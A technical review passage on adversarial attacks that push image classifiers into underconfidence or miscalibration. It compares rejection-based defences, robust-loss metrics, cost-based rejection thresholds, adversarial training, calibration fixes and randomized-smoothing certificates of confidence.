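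Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended on which answers people could choose from, and fell to near chance once they controlled for this and other details of the design. Participants should therefore choose from all ten classes, in shuffled positions, plus "unsure". Anyone who picks "unsure" should then give a best guess. The guesses give a distribution over the ten classes for the KL score, and the share of "unsure" answers helps separate each person's own doubt from disagreement between people.

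Researchers should base the exclusion rule only on obvious clean images and fix it before they collect data. Excluding people for their answers to perturbed images would bias the result, since it could remove the participants whom the attack had made unsure. Thresholds in existing studies vary widely. Peterson and colleagues required 75% on obvious clean images and excluded 14 of 2,571 people, while Wei and colleagues required 70% and excluded 154 of 400. Borji required only 55%, because even attentive people find clean CIFAR-10 images hard.

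## When low confidence counts as an error

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier should be confident about a perturbed image that still clearly shows, say, a frog. Some train classifiers to be unsure about perturbed images so that a system can filter them out. They would count it as a successful defence if the classifier gave equal probability to every class. Others would count the same output as a successful attack, because the system rejects an image it could have classified and leaves the work to people.

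### Training a classifier to be unsure

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to predict the correct class confidently throughout the norm ball. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this behaviour generalizes poorly beyond the ball. A network can't keep confidently predicting "frog" in every direction, because other classes lie further out. Attackers therefore often find confident errors just outside the ball, or in a ball with a different norm. A uniform output is reasonable almost anywhere between the classes, so it generalizes more safely.

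Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), uses batches that are half clean and half attacked. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that gives a wrong class the highest confidence, since the system would reject an unsure mistake anyway. The network then learns to match a target that depends on the size of δ:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\, u, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

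Here $e_y$ puts all the probability on the true class, and u is the uniform distribution. The target is a form of label smoothing that gets stronger with distance, and it flattens quickly. With ten classes, it gives the true class a probability of 0.41 at a tenth of the budget, 0.15 at a quarter and 0.10 at the full budget.

This can also help accuracy. If two inputs with different labels lie exactly ε apart, ordinary adversarial training uses both labels as targets at each point, and the best classifier for that objective gets the rarer input wrong. CCAT's target at distance ε is a uniform output, so its best classifier gets both inputs right.

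After training, the system rejects any image whose maximum probability falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They count errors only among images that can pass the threshold. The table compares CCAT with adversarial training that uses the same mixture of clean and attacked images and the same option to reject. SVHN is the set of house-number photographs.

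| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, without rejection | 3.4% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $\ell_2$, length 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

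CCAT's advantage is largest against kinds of attack that neither network was trained on. Against the attack used in training, it was better on SVHN and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Training on attacked images alone narrowed the gap on SVHN, to 48.3%, and widened it on CIFAR-10, to 59.9%.

This protection makes rejection very easy to trigger. The SVHN threshold was about 0.6, and the target's top probability drops below that when a change uses about 6% of the budget, which is less than half a colour level. A network that matched its target exactly would reject adversarial images with changes that small.

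### When rejection is the harm

Ledda and colleagues point out that an attacker who makes a hospital's model unsure can cause unnecessary further analyses. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a perturbed speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to adjust the speed.

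Attackers can also profit from referrals. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2025) studies systems that send each case either to a model or to one of several experts. If a specialist charges for every case, an accomplice can perturb the inputs to send more cases to that specialist and share the fees. The fraud works even if the specialist answers every case correctly.

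Much of the disagreement depends on whose input the attacker perturbs. If someone alters their own image to get it past a filter, rejecting the image deprives them of nothing they were entitled to. If an attacker alters another person's medical scan or a road sign, rejection harms the patient or the drivers, so CCAT is much better suited to filters than to scans.

### Three scores for the same classifier

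Standard robust error is the share of test inputs for which some perturbation in the norm ball makes the classifier output anything other than the true label. A rejection therefore counts as an error.

Robust error with detection does not count rejecting a perturbed input as an error. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) counts an error if the system misclassifies the clean input, rejects the clean input, or accepts some perturbed version of it with a wrong label. Rejecting a clean input must count as an error because a system that rejected everything would otherwise have a perfect score.

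The total robust loss, which Chen and colleagues propose, lets the cost of a rejection depend on the size of the perturbation. For each test input, the attacker picks the most costly perturbation in the ball:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{cost}(x')\Bigr], \qquad \mathrm{cost}(x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{accepted with a wrong label} \\ \ell(\|x'-x\|) & \text{rejected} \\ 0 & \text{accepted with the true label} \end{cases}$$

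The rejection cost ℓ lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the perturbation size r grows. In the step loss, ℓ is 1 for perturbations up to a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the budget $\varepsilon$ and 0 beyond that. In the ramp loss, ℓ falls smoothly as $(1 - r/\varepsilon)^t$.

The right loss for rejections varies between applications, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of robust error, R(α). An input counts as an error if the system rejects some perturbation within a fraction α of the budget, or accepts and mislabels one anywhere within the full budget. R(0) is the robust error with detection, and R(1) is the standard robust error. The total robust loss is $R(\alpha_0)$ under the step loss, and the area under the curve under the ramp loss with t = 1.

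Take 100 inputs that a system accepts and classifies correctly before an attack. Under attack:

- 5 can be accepted with a wrong label;
- 40 others can be forced into rejection by a perturbation of less than a quarter of the budget;
- 30 more can be forced into rejection, but only by a larger perturbation;
- 25 keep their correct label throughout the ball.

The standard robust error is 5 + 40 + 30, or 75%. Robust error with detection is 5%. With a step loss that counts rejections as errors for perturbations up to a quarter of the budget, the total robust loss is 5 + 40, or 45%. A paper could accurately report any of these as the system's error under attack.

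The ramp loss depends on the size of the smallest perturbation that forces a rejection. Suppose this is a tenth of the budget for each of the 40 inputs and six tenths for each of the 30. A ramp with t = 1 then assigns a loss of 0.9 to each of the 40 and 0.4 to each of the 30, so the total is 5 + 36 + 12, or 53%.

Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, assign every rejection the same penalty d, between 0 and 0.5, regardless of distance. With d = 0.2, the 70 forced rejections add 14 points to the 5 from wrong answers, for a loss of 19%.

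### How much does free rejection buy?

Tramèr proves that, if computing time is no concern, a system that may reject perturbed inputs without penalty can handle perturbations at most twice as large as one that must classify them, even though its task seems much easier. Given a system with a low robust error with detection at ε, one can build an ordinary classifier that is equally robust at ε/2.

The classifier first runs the system on the perturbed input and uses the system's label if there is one. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 for one the system accepts, and uses that point's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Every point searched is at most ε from the original, so if the system accepts it, the label is right. The search is far too slow for real networks, but the proof gives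 a useful check on published claims.

Tramèr found that the results claimed for 12 of 14 published detection defences implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. Many of these defences failed completely in later tests.

Researchers still use the score that doesn't count rejecting a perturbed image as an error. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and compares it with a previous best of 66.6%. Its system could reject perturbed images without penalty and adapt to the unlabelled test images, while the earlier system could do neither. A year later, a model by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% without rejecting any images.

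### Charging for small perturbations

To measure R(α), Chen and colleagues ran two kinds of attack. One searched the full ball for confident wrong answers, and the other searched the smaller ball for rejections. Against systems with a confidence threshold, the second attack minimised the maximum softmax probability, which makes it an underconfidence attack. Few other results show how such attacks affect systems that can reject inputs.

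On handwritten digits, CCAT scored well on the older measures, rejecting 1.8% of clean images and reaching 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the test images, the attack found a version changed by at most 0.02, about five colour levels, that CCAT rejected.

Chen and colleagues' defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), uses an adversarially trained classifier. It runs a short PGD attack within a small radius of each input image and rejects the image if the label changes. In effect, it rejects images close to the decision boundary. If every clean image is at least 0.75ε from the boundary and CPR rejects anything within 0.25ε of it, no perturbation up to 0.5ε can cause a rejection, and none up to ε can cause an accepted error. The total robust loss would then be zero for any step loss with $\alpha_0$ up to 0.5.

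The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is the form of adversarial training used in the conformal prediction experiments.

| Method | Step, $\alpha_0$ = 0 | Step, $\alpha_0$ = 0.01 | Step, $\alpha_0$ = 0.05 | Ramp, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
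| CCAT | 72.3% | 72.9% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 43.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 46.4% |
| TRADES with CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 45.7% |

CCAT's loss reached 100% as soon as rejections within 5% of the budget counted as errors, while the other methods' losses hardly changed. However, 5% of this budget is 0.4 of a colour level, which rounding would remove from an ordinary image file. A change of one whole level would probably also trigger rejection, but the experiment doesn't test this. The result on digits doesn't have this rounding problem.

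CCAT also did worse than plain adversarial training when rejection carried no penalty, with a loss of 72.3% against 50.0%. Much of this came from a stronger attack, which targets each wrong class separately and tries several step sizes. The attack reduced CCAT's robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 from 43.7% to 27.7%. On SVHN, with perturbations of up to 16/255, it reduced the accuracy from 62.3% to 9.1%, removing most of the apparent robustness to larger $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Chen and colleagues tested only $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so CCAT may still have an advantage in other norms.

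CPR's ranking depends on how rejections are scored. On digits at a budget of 0.3, TRADES with CPR had a loss of 4.2% under a step loss with $\alpha_0$ = 0.05, compared with 6.1% for TRADES with a confidence threshold. Under the ramp loss with t = 1, the losses were 29.2% and 9.5%, respectively. When every rejection counted as an error, TRADES with CPR had a robust accuracy of at most 0.4%, compared with 89.3% for TRADES without rejection. CPR is also slower to use because it runs a small attack on every image it receives.

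### Do larger perturbations deserve rejection?

Chen and colleagues reason that a system should classify slightly perturbed images correctly, but that rejection may be the best option for larger perturbations, which are harder to classify. Larger perturbations can also change what people see, and a system shouldn't be penalized for rejecting a picture of a frog that no longer looks like one.

However, this seldom happens within the usual budget. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid after attacks at the full 8/255. A step loss with $\alpha_0$ = 0.25 penalises rejections only for perturbations of up to two colour levels, so many rejections of images that people can still label would go unpenalised.

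Review time doesn't fall with distance either. A doctor needs about as long to read a scan perturbed by eight levels as one perturbed by two. An attacker who wants to overload the doctor will use the whole perturbation budget. In the example with 100 inputs, such an attacker can force at least 70 rejections, so a hospital that planned for 40 would have far too few reviewers.

A rejection penalty that depends on the image would be easier to defend, and Chen and colleagues mention it as future work. Rejecting an image that nearly everyone calls a frog could carry the full penalty, while rejecting one that divides people evenly could carry little or none. This requires human labels for the perturbed images, which nobody has collected for uncertainty attacks. Without them, an evaluation should at least report the curve at α = 1, where every forced rejection counts.

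### Choosing a threshold from costs

Chow gave the basic rule for when to reject an input instead of answering. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) states it for any number of classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, answering with a top probability of $p_m$ has an expected loss of $1 - p_m$. The system should therefore reject when $p_m < 1 - c$. If the loss from a wrong answer is 50 times the loss from a rejection, $c$ is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98.

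#### Medical review

In medicine, false positives and false negatives are rarely equally harmful. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to having a doctor review a scan, 5 to an unnecessary follow-up and 100 to a missed tumour. If the model gives a tumour probability of p, the expected loss is 100p for answering "clear" and 5(1 − p) for answering "tumour". The system should answer "clear" when p is below 0.01, answer "tumour" when p is above 0.8, and refer everything in between to a doctor.

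These sensible thresholds leave the system vulnerable to attack. An attacker can force a referral for a clear scan with p = 0.001 by raising p to just above 0.01. The entropy at p = 0.01 is 0.056 nats, 8% of the two-class maximum, so an attack can overload the doctors with referrals while the outputs stay far from uniform.

A flood of referrals also raises the cost of each review, because every extra review delays another patient when doctors are overloaded. If that cost rises to 3, the same calculation narrows the range for referral to between 0.03 and 0.4. Scans with a tumour probability of 2% would then come back as "clear". The attack on availability would have made the hospital accept more missed tumours, even though the attacker never changed a label.

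Montreuil and colleagues' formulation counts the expert's mistakes as well as the consultation fee, which is realistic because a referral doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are right, but an uncertainty attack makes them wrong. The hospital can set its thresholds from ordinary cases, but it has to measure separately how many referrals an attacker could force.

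#### Automated filtering

An automated filter may wrongly reject an input with no person to correct the mistake. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) includes such a filter for language models, which rejects a prompt as adversarial if the entropy of the model's first output token exceeds a threshold. The threshold is based on the average entropy in each dataset, so it partly accounts for naturally uncertain tasks, but it doesn't account for the harm of rejecting a legitimate prompt or accepting an adversarial one.

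Setting an entropy threshold by weighing the harm of each kind of error requires knowing q, the share of attacks among prompts with a given entropy. If letting an attack through is nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate prompt, the filter should block when 9q > 1 − q, or when q is above 10%. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and entropy above some level is 20 times as common among attacks as among legitimate prompts. Then only about 2% of the prompts above that level are attacks, so the filter should let them through.

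If attackers can also raise the entropy of other people's prompts, high entropy becomes weaker evidence that the sender is an attacker. The filter would need a higher threshold or other evidence to avoid blocking the people it is meant to protect.

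## Defences and guarantees

Adversarial training is the natural defence to try first because it is the best-tested protection against misclassification attacks. Its results against uncertainty attacks are mixed so far. It preserved some of the speed of early-exit networks, but one Bayesian network trained this way did worse than an undefended one. Ledda and colleagues (2024) tested many networks and concluded that no special defence is needed because ordinary adversarial training already protects uncertainty estimates.

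### The uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues attack every image twice within the same norm ball. The underconfidence attack minimises uniform cross-entropy, and the overconfidence attack pushes the image further towards the class the network already predicts. The difference between the two resulting entropies is the image's uncertainty span, and its average over a dataset is the mean uncertainty span, or MUS:

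$$\mathrm{MUS} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p(x+\delta^{\uparrow})) - H(p(x+\delta^{\downarrow}))\bigr]$$

Here $\delta^{\uparrow}$ is the perturbation that raises entropy and $\delta^{\downarrow}$ is the one that lowers it. A second measure averages the squared spans, which gives more weight to images whose entropy the attacker can change a lot.

A small MUS means that an attacker can change the entropy only slightly in either direction. But a MUS of 0.5 nats could mean that the attacker can raise entropy by 0.5 nats, lower it by 0.5 nats, or do some of each, and only the increase matters to a hospital worried about unnecessary referrals.

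### Why adversarial training might help

The theoretical argument uses two classes, A and B. Suppose that images identical to x have label A with probability z, and that the network gives A a probability of α. Ordinary training minimises

$$-z\log\alpha - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha)$$

and the best choice is α = z. In adversarial training, an attacker lowers the probability of whichever label is correct by some amount β, so the loss becomes

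$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

This probability is closer to one half than z is, so the network has higher entropy on clean images than it would after ordinary training. For example, with z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network gives A a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy is 0.57 nats instead of 0.33.

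The theorem covers only clean entropy, so Ledda and colleagues add two informal arguments for a smaller span. First, with two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so a network that resists label changes also keeps the attacker from reaching that maximum. Second, the network's entropy starts higher, so an overconfidence attack must lower it more to reach any given low value.

Neither argument rules out a large increase in entropy. In the same example, the attack lowers the probability of A from 0.74 to 0.54. The predicted label is still A, so the result would count as a success in a test of robust accuracy, but the entropy is now 0.69 nats, more than 99% of the maximum. The higher starting entropy also helps an attacker who wants the image rejected, because the entropy is already closer to the rejection threshold.

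The derivation has a further weakness when an image has only one possible label. Then z = 1, the second term of the loss disappears, and the best choice is α = 1, which doesn't increase entropy. (The formula gives 1 − β when z = 1, but that value doesn't minimise the loss.) Photographs in a benchmark normally appear once, with one label, so the theorem can't fully explain why adversarially trained networks are less confident on them. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes two classes and training that reaches equilibrium, and they offer it as a guide for research rather than a complete theory.

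### Twenty-three robust classifiers

Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench. They perturbed 8,000 test images from each dataset, using 150 steps of PGD and the benchmark's usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table lists some of these networks by their RobustBench names. Robust accuracy is the best-known accuracy under misclassification attacks.

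| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | MUS, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Addepalli2022Efficient | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 |
| Cui2023Decoupled | 92.2% | 67.7% | 0.347 |
| Peng2023Robust | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 |
| Xu2023Exploring | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| Liu2023Comprehensive, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 |
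| Liu2023Comprehensive, Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.797 |
| Salman2020Do, ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 1.850 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 |

The CIFAR-10 values run from 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy, and the ImageNet values from 20% to 33%. Another CIFAR-10 network had a MUS of only 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues warn that this result is unreliable. The network's design is known to obscure its gradients, so PGD may have failed to find the right perturbations.

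Robust accuracy is a poor guide to MUS. On CIFAR-10, the Addepalli network has the smallest reliable MUS although it is one of the three least robust to misclassification, and the Xu network has the largest MUS but is in the middle of the robustness ranking. On ImageNet, the Swin-L network has more than twice the robust accuracy of the Salman ResNet-18 and almost the same MUS. Without the unreliable network, the published figures give a rank correlation between high robust accuracy and low MUS of about 0.44 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on ImageNet. These correlations are based on only 14 and 8 networks, so either could easily be due to chance.

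The attack's effect also varies widely between images. For four of the CIFAR-10 networks, the underconfidence attack split the images into two groups, one that stayed at an entropy near 0.1 nats and one that jumped to around 1.6 nats, about 70% of the maximum. Three of the ImageNet networks had a similar peak at about 5.2 nats, or 75% of the maximum. A system that rejects high-entropy inputs would reject most of the images in those upper groups, even though the average span looks modest.

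#### Signed calibration error

The usual expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a network is too confident or not confident enough. Ledda and colleagues therefore remove the absolute value and use a signed version, in which positive values mean underconfidence:

$$\text{s-ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

(Their printed formula has the two terms in the opposite order, which doesn't match their tables.)

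Before any attack, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 7 of the 8 ImageNet networks were underconfident, as the theorem predicts. The underconfidence attack raised the signed error of the CIFAR-10 networks by 0.05 to 0.18, except for the network with the unreliable MUS. These increases may understate the loss of confidence. The signed error adds up the bins without taking absolute values, so it equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. Because the attack can change the predicted label, accuracy may fall along with confidence, which would leave the signed error almost unchanged.

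The same relationship helps to explain the Addepalli network's small span. Its signed error on clean images was 0.39 and its accuracy was 0.857, so its average confidence was about 0.47. With ten classes, confidence can't fall below 0.1, so at most about 46% of the clean images could have had confidence above 0.9. A system that rejects inputs with confidence below 0.9 would therefore reject more than half of these images without any attack.

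#### The missing baseline

Ledda and colleagues did not measure the span for any undefended classifier, so we can't tell from their 23 networks how much adversarial training reduces it. The only undefended network they attacked is a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Its MUS, averaged over pixels, was 2.64 nats out of a maximum of 3.04, compared with 0.25 for an adversarially trained network. The two networks also have different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

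A separate test used overconfidence attacks to disguise unfamiliar images. Five of six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks could still partly separate CIFAR-10 images from attacked CIFAR-100 images. Their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. The score of the sixth, the Xu network, fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing. But when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, the Xu network was the best of the six, and the attack lowered its score only from 0.94 to 0.91.

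### Defended and undefended classifiers compared

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) provide the missing comparison for classifiers. They attacked a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The attacks may change the confidence but not the predicted label. The table gives the calibration error in percent, calculated using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

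| Training and attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attack | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Standard, confidence lowered | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| Standard, confidence raised | 5.2 | 23.7 |
| Adversarial, no attack | 20.7 | 9.0 |
| Adversarial, confidence lowered | 25.6 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial, confidence raised | 11.9 | 0.9 |

Adversarial training clearly helped on ImageNet. The underconfidence attack raised the standard network's error by 21.5 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by only 4.5. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised their errors by 8.8 and 4.9 points respectively, but the adversarially trained network had a larger error before the attack than the standard network had after it.

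The strangest result is in the last row, where raising the confidence of the adversarially trained networks improved their calibration, presumably because they had been underconfident.

The figures for the standard CIFAR-10 network are probably too low, because the rule against changing the label can make the search stall. Obadinma's underconfidence attack, with a larger budget, raised the ECE of an undefended network on CIFAR-100 to 54%. A stronger search would probably make adversarial training look more useful.

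### Rewarding high entropy

A more direct approach is to reward high entropy during training. Ledda and colleagues' theorem might make this look attractive, since it links robustness to higher entropy on clean images. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, trained networks to minimise

$$-\log p_y - \lambda H(p)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true label, and λ, set to 2, controls the strength of the reward. This is the confidence penalty from the earlier discussion of loss functions. They measured accuracy under misclassification attacks with a budget of 8/255. The table gives their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

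| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Entropy reward | 94.7% | 37.5% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.5% | 48.9% | 43.0% |
| Adversarial with entropy reward | 87.9% | 53.9% | 46.0% |

Without adversarial training, most of the protection came from misleading gradients. A ten-step attack built on a different network cut accuracy to 13.3%, doing more damage than the attack with full access to the model, which should have been stronger. Jin and colleagues also tried 10,000 random perturbations on each image that had withstood the gradient attack, and at least one succeeded on about 6% of those images.

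Adding the reward to adversarial training gave a modest improvement, which was larger against attacks stronger than those used in training. At 16/255, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD rose from 10.3% to 19.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.5%, and accuracy under 40 steps at 8/255 rose from 19.6% to 26.1%.

Jin and colleagues didn't test attacks on uncertainty, and the training objective may make the network unsure even without an attack. For an image whose label is certain, the loss with λ = 2 is lowest when the true class has a probability of about one third and the nine others share the rest equally. The entropy of that output is 2.1 nats, or 91% of the maximum. An attack could barely raise the entropy of a network that achieved this objective perfectly, but any system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would already reject every image.

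A network can have a small MUS simply because it is unsure about every input. For example, dividing all of a network's logits by 1,000 would make every output almost uniform and bring its MUS close to zero without changing any predicted label. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold so that it rejects the same share of clean images, say 5%, and then count how many more images an attacker could get rejected.

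### Recalibration and special training

Obadinma tested a wider range of defences on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and the traffic signs, using the maximum miscalibration attack. This attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones. The defences fall into several groups:

- Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant fitted to clean data, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve to the confidence scores.
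- Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) alters the scores a network returns, in order to mislead attackers who rely on queries.
- Calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT) trains the network on images from white-box calibration attacks, which change its confidence in both directions but keep the predicted label.
- Compression scaling moves low confidence scores into a narrower, higher range after the network has produced them.

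The table gives the results on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | ResNet-50 accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | ViT accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 93.8% | 0.014 | 0.568 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 93.8% | 0.023 | 0.405 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 93.8% | 0.106 | 0.200 |
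| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 88.6% | 0.066 | 0.519 |
| CAAT | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 92.2% | 0.026 | 0.537 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 93.8% | 0.044 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling and splines improved calibration on clean images, but under attack both left ResNet-50 slightly worse calibrated than it was with no defence. This is unsurprising, since both corrections were fitted only to clean images.

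Calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT) was designed for this threat but protected less well than ordinary adversarial training. The gap was much wider on some datasets than on others. For ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, the expected calibration error after the attack was 0.264 with CAAT and 0.079 with ordinary adversarial training. One likely reason is that the white-box calibration attacks are weak, so the network trains on mild examples. CAAT reduces accuracy less, by about 4 points for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, compared with 9 for ordinary adversarial training.

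Obadinma also tested three leading RobustBench networks on CIFAR-100. Two of them had the smallest increases in ECE of any defence on that dataset, from 0.190 to 0.209 and from 0.185 to 0.214. The third network's ECE rose from 0.137 to 0.248. The three networks were only 62% to 69% accurate, and Obadinma considers them unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration because they were so badly calibrated before the attack.

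#### What compression scaling repairs

Compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six combinations of network and dataset. The method divides the range of confidence into bins and maps each bin to a narrower, higher one. For each image, it then finds the temperature that produces the new confidence. Changing the temperature can't change which class ranks first, so the method doesn't affect accuracy.

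Suppose the method maps scores from 0 to 0.5 onto 0.8 to 0.9, and scores from 0.5 to 1 onto 0.9 to 1. An attack that used to lower an image's confidence from 0.95 to 0.45 now lowers it from 0.99 to 0.89. If the network is right 88% of the time and the attack does this to every image, the gap between accuracy and confidence shrinks from 0.43 to 0.01, which makes the ECE look excellent.

However, compression scaling doesn't change the order of the images when they are ranked by score. A system that used to reject scores below 0.5 has to reject scores below 0.9 to treat clean images the same way, and it will then reject exactly the same attacked images as before. If the attack has moved the wrong predictions to the top of the ranking, as ACE does, they stay there. Compression scaling therefore helps people who read the scores as probabilities, provided the network is accurate, but it doesn't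 protect a system that uses the scores to decide what to reject.

AAA works by misleading attackers who read the returned probabilities, so it would probably do little against the black-box version of ACE, which needs only predicted labels.

### Certified confidence

These results all depend on which attacks researchers tried, and a better attack could overturn them. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every perturbation up to a given size. Most certificates guarantee only the predicted label, but *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) extends one widely used method to cover confidence.

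Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an ordinary network by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and running the network on each. In the standard version, the network's prediction for each noisy copy counts as one vote for a class. If the image changes slightly, the distribution of its noisy copies still largely overlaps with the original distribution, so the share of votes for each class can change only a little.

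Votes discard the information that an uncertainty attack targets. If 95% of the copies vote for "frog", the certified radius is 1.64σ, whether the network was 99% or 51% sure of each vote. Kumar and colleagues therefore average the softmax scores. Let s be a lower bound on the average score of the predicted class. For every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of at most R, the new average score is at least

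$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(s) - R/\sigma\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table applies this formula to an average score of 0.95, for colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Noise σ | R = 0.1 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

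On a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.25 corresponds to changing every colour value by about one level. Changing every value by eight levels (8/255) gives a length of 1.74, at which the guarantee is weak. More noise gives better bounds for the same score, but makes a score of 0.95 much harder to reach. Even noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 colour levels.

#### Using the whole distribution of scores

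The formula above assumes the worst arrangement of scores with the given average, in which the network gives the class a probability of 1 on one side of a line and 0 on the other. Real scores are seldom so extreme. For example, if every noisy copy scored 0.55, no perturbation could change the average, but the formula would guarantee a score above 0.5 only up to a radius of 0.13σ.

Kumar and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by also recording the share of copies that score above each of several levels. Suppose 99% of the copies score at least 0.9, and σ and R are both 0.25. The average after any perturbation is then at least 0.9 × Φ(2.33 − 1), or 0.82. For an average of 0.95, the simple formula guarantees only 0.74. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the tighter method certified significantly larger radii.

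#### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network remains as easy to attack as before. It also holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, because the method estimates the scores from a sample of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies and that probability, the estimates can be off by about 0.006. Running the network 100,000 times for each image instead of once would be far too slow for many of the systems that an uncertainty attack might target.

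A guaranteed minimum confidence also limits entropy, but only loosely. With ten classes and a top probability of at least 0.74, the entropy can still reach 1.14 nats if the other nine classes are equally likely. The certificate would therefore protect a system that rejects inputs with confidence below 0.7, but not one that rejects inputs with entropy above 1 nat.

Obadinma applied Kumar and colleagues' method to images from calibration attacks and found that the certified lower bounds hardly differed from those of the original images, though the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell. Because the attacks had targeted ordinary networks, this result is weak evidence about an attacker who targets the smoothed classifier directly, and the certificate itself is better evidence for that case.

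### Certified calibration

A bound on the confidence for each image doesn't establish how far confidence can drift from accuracy across a whole set of images. Emde and colleagues argue that this matters because operators monitor calibration and may withdraw a model when its calibration worsens. An attacker could therefore get a model withdrawn without causing any wrong labels.

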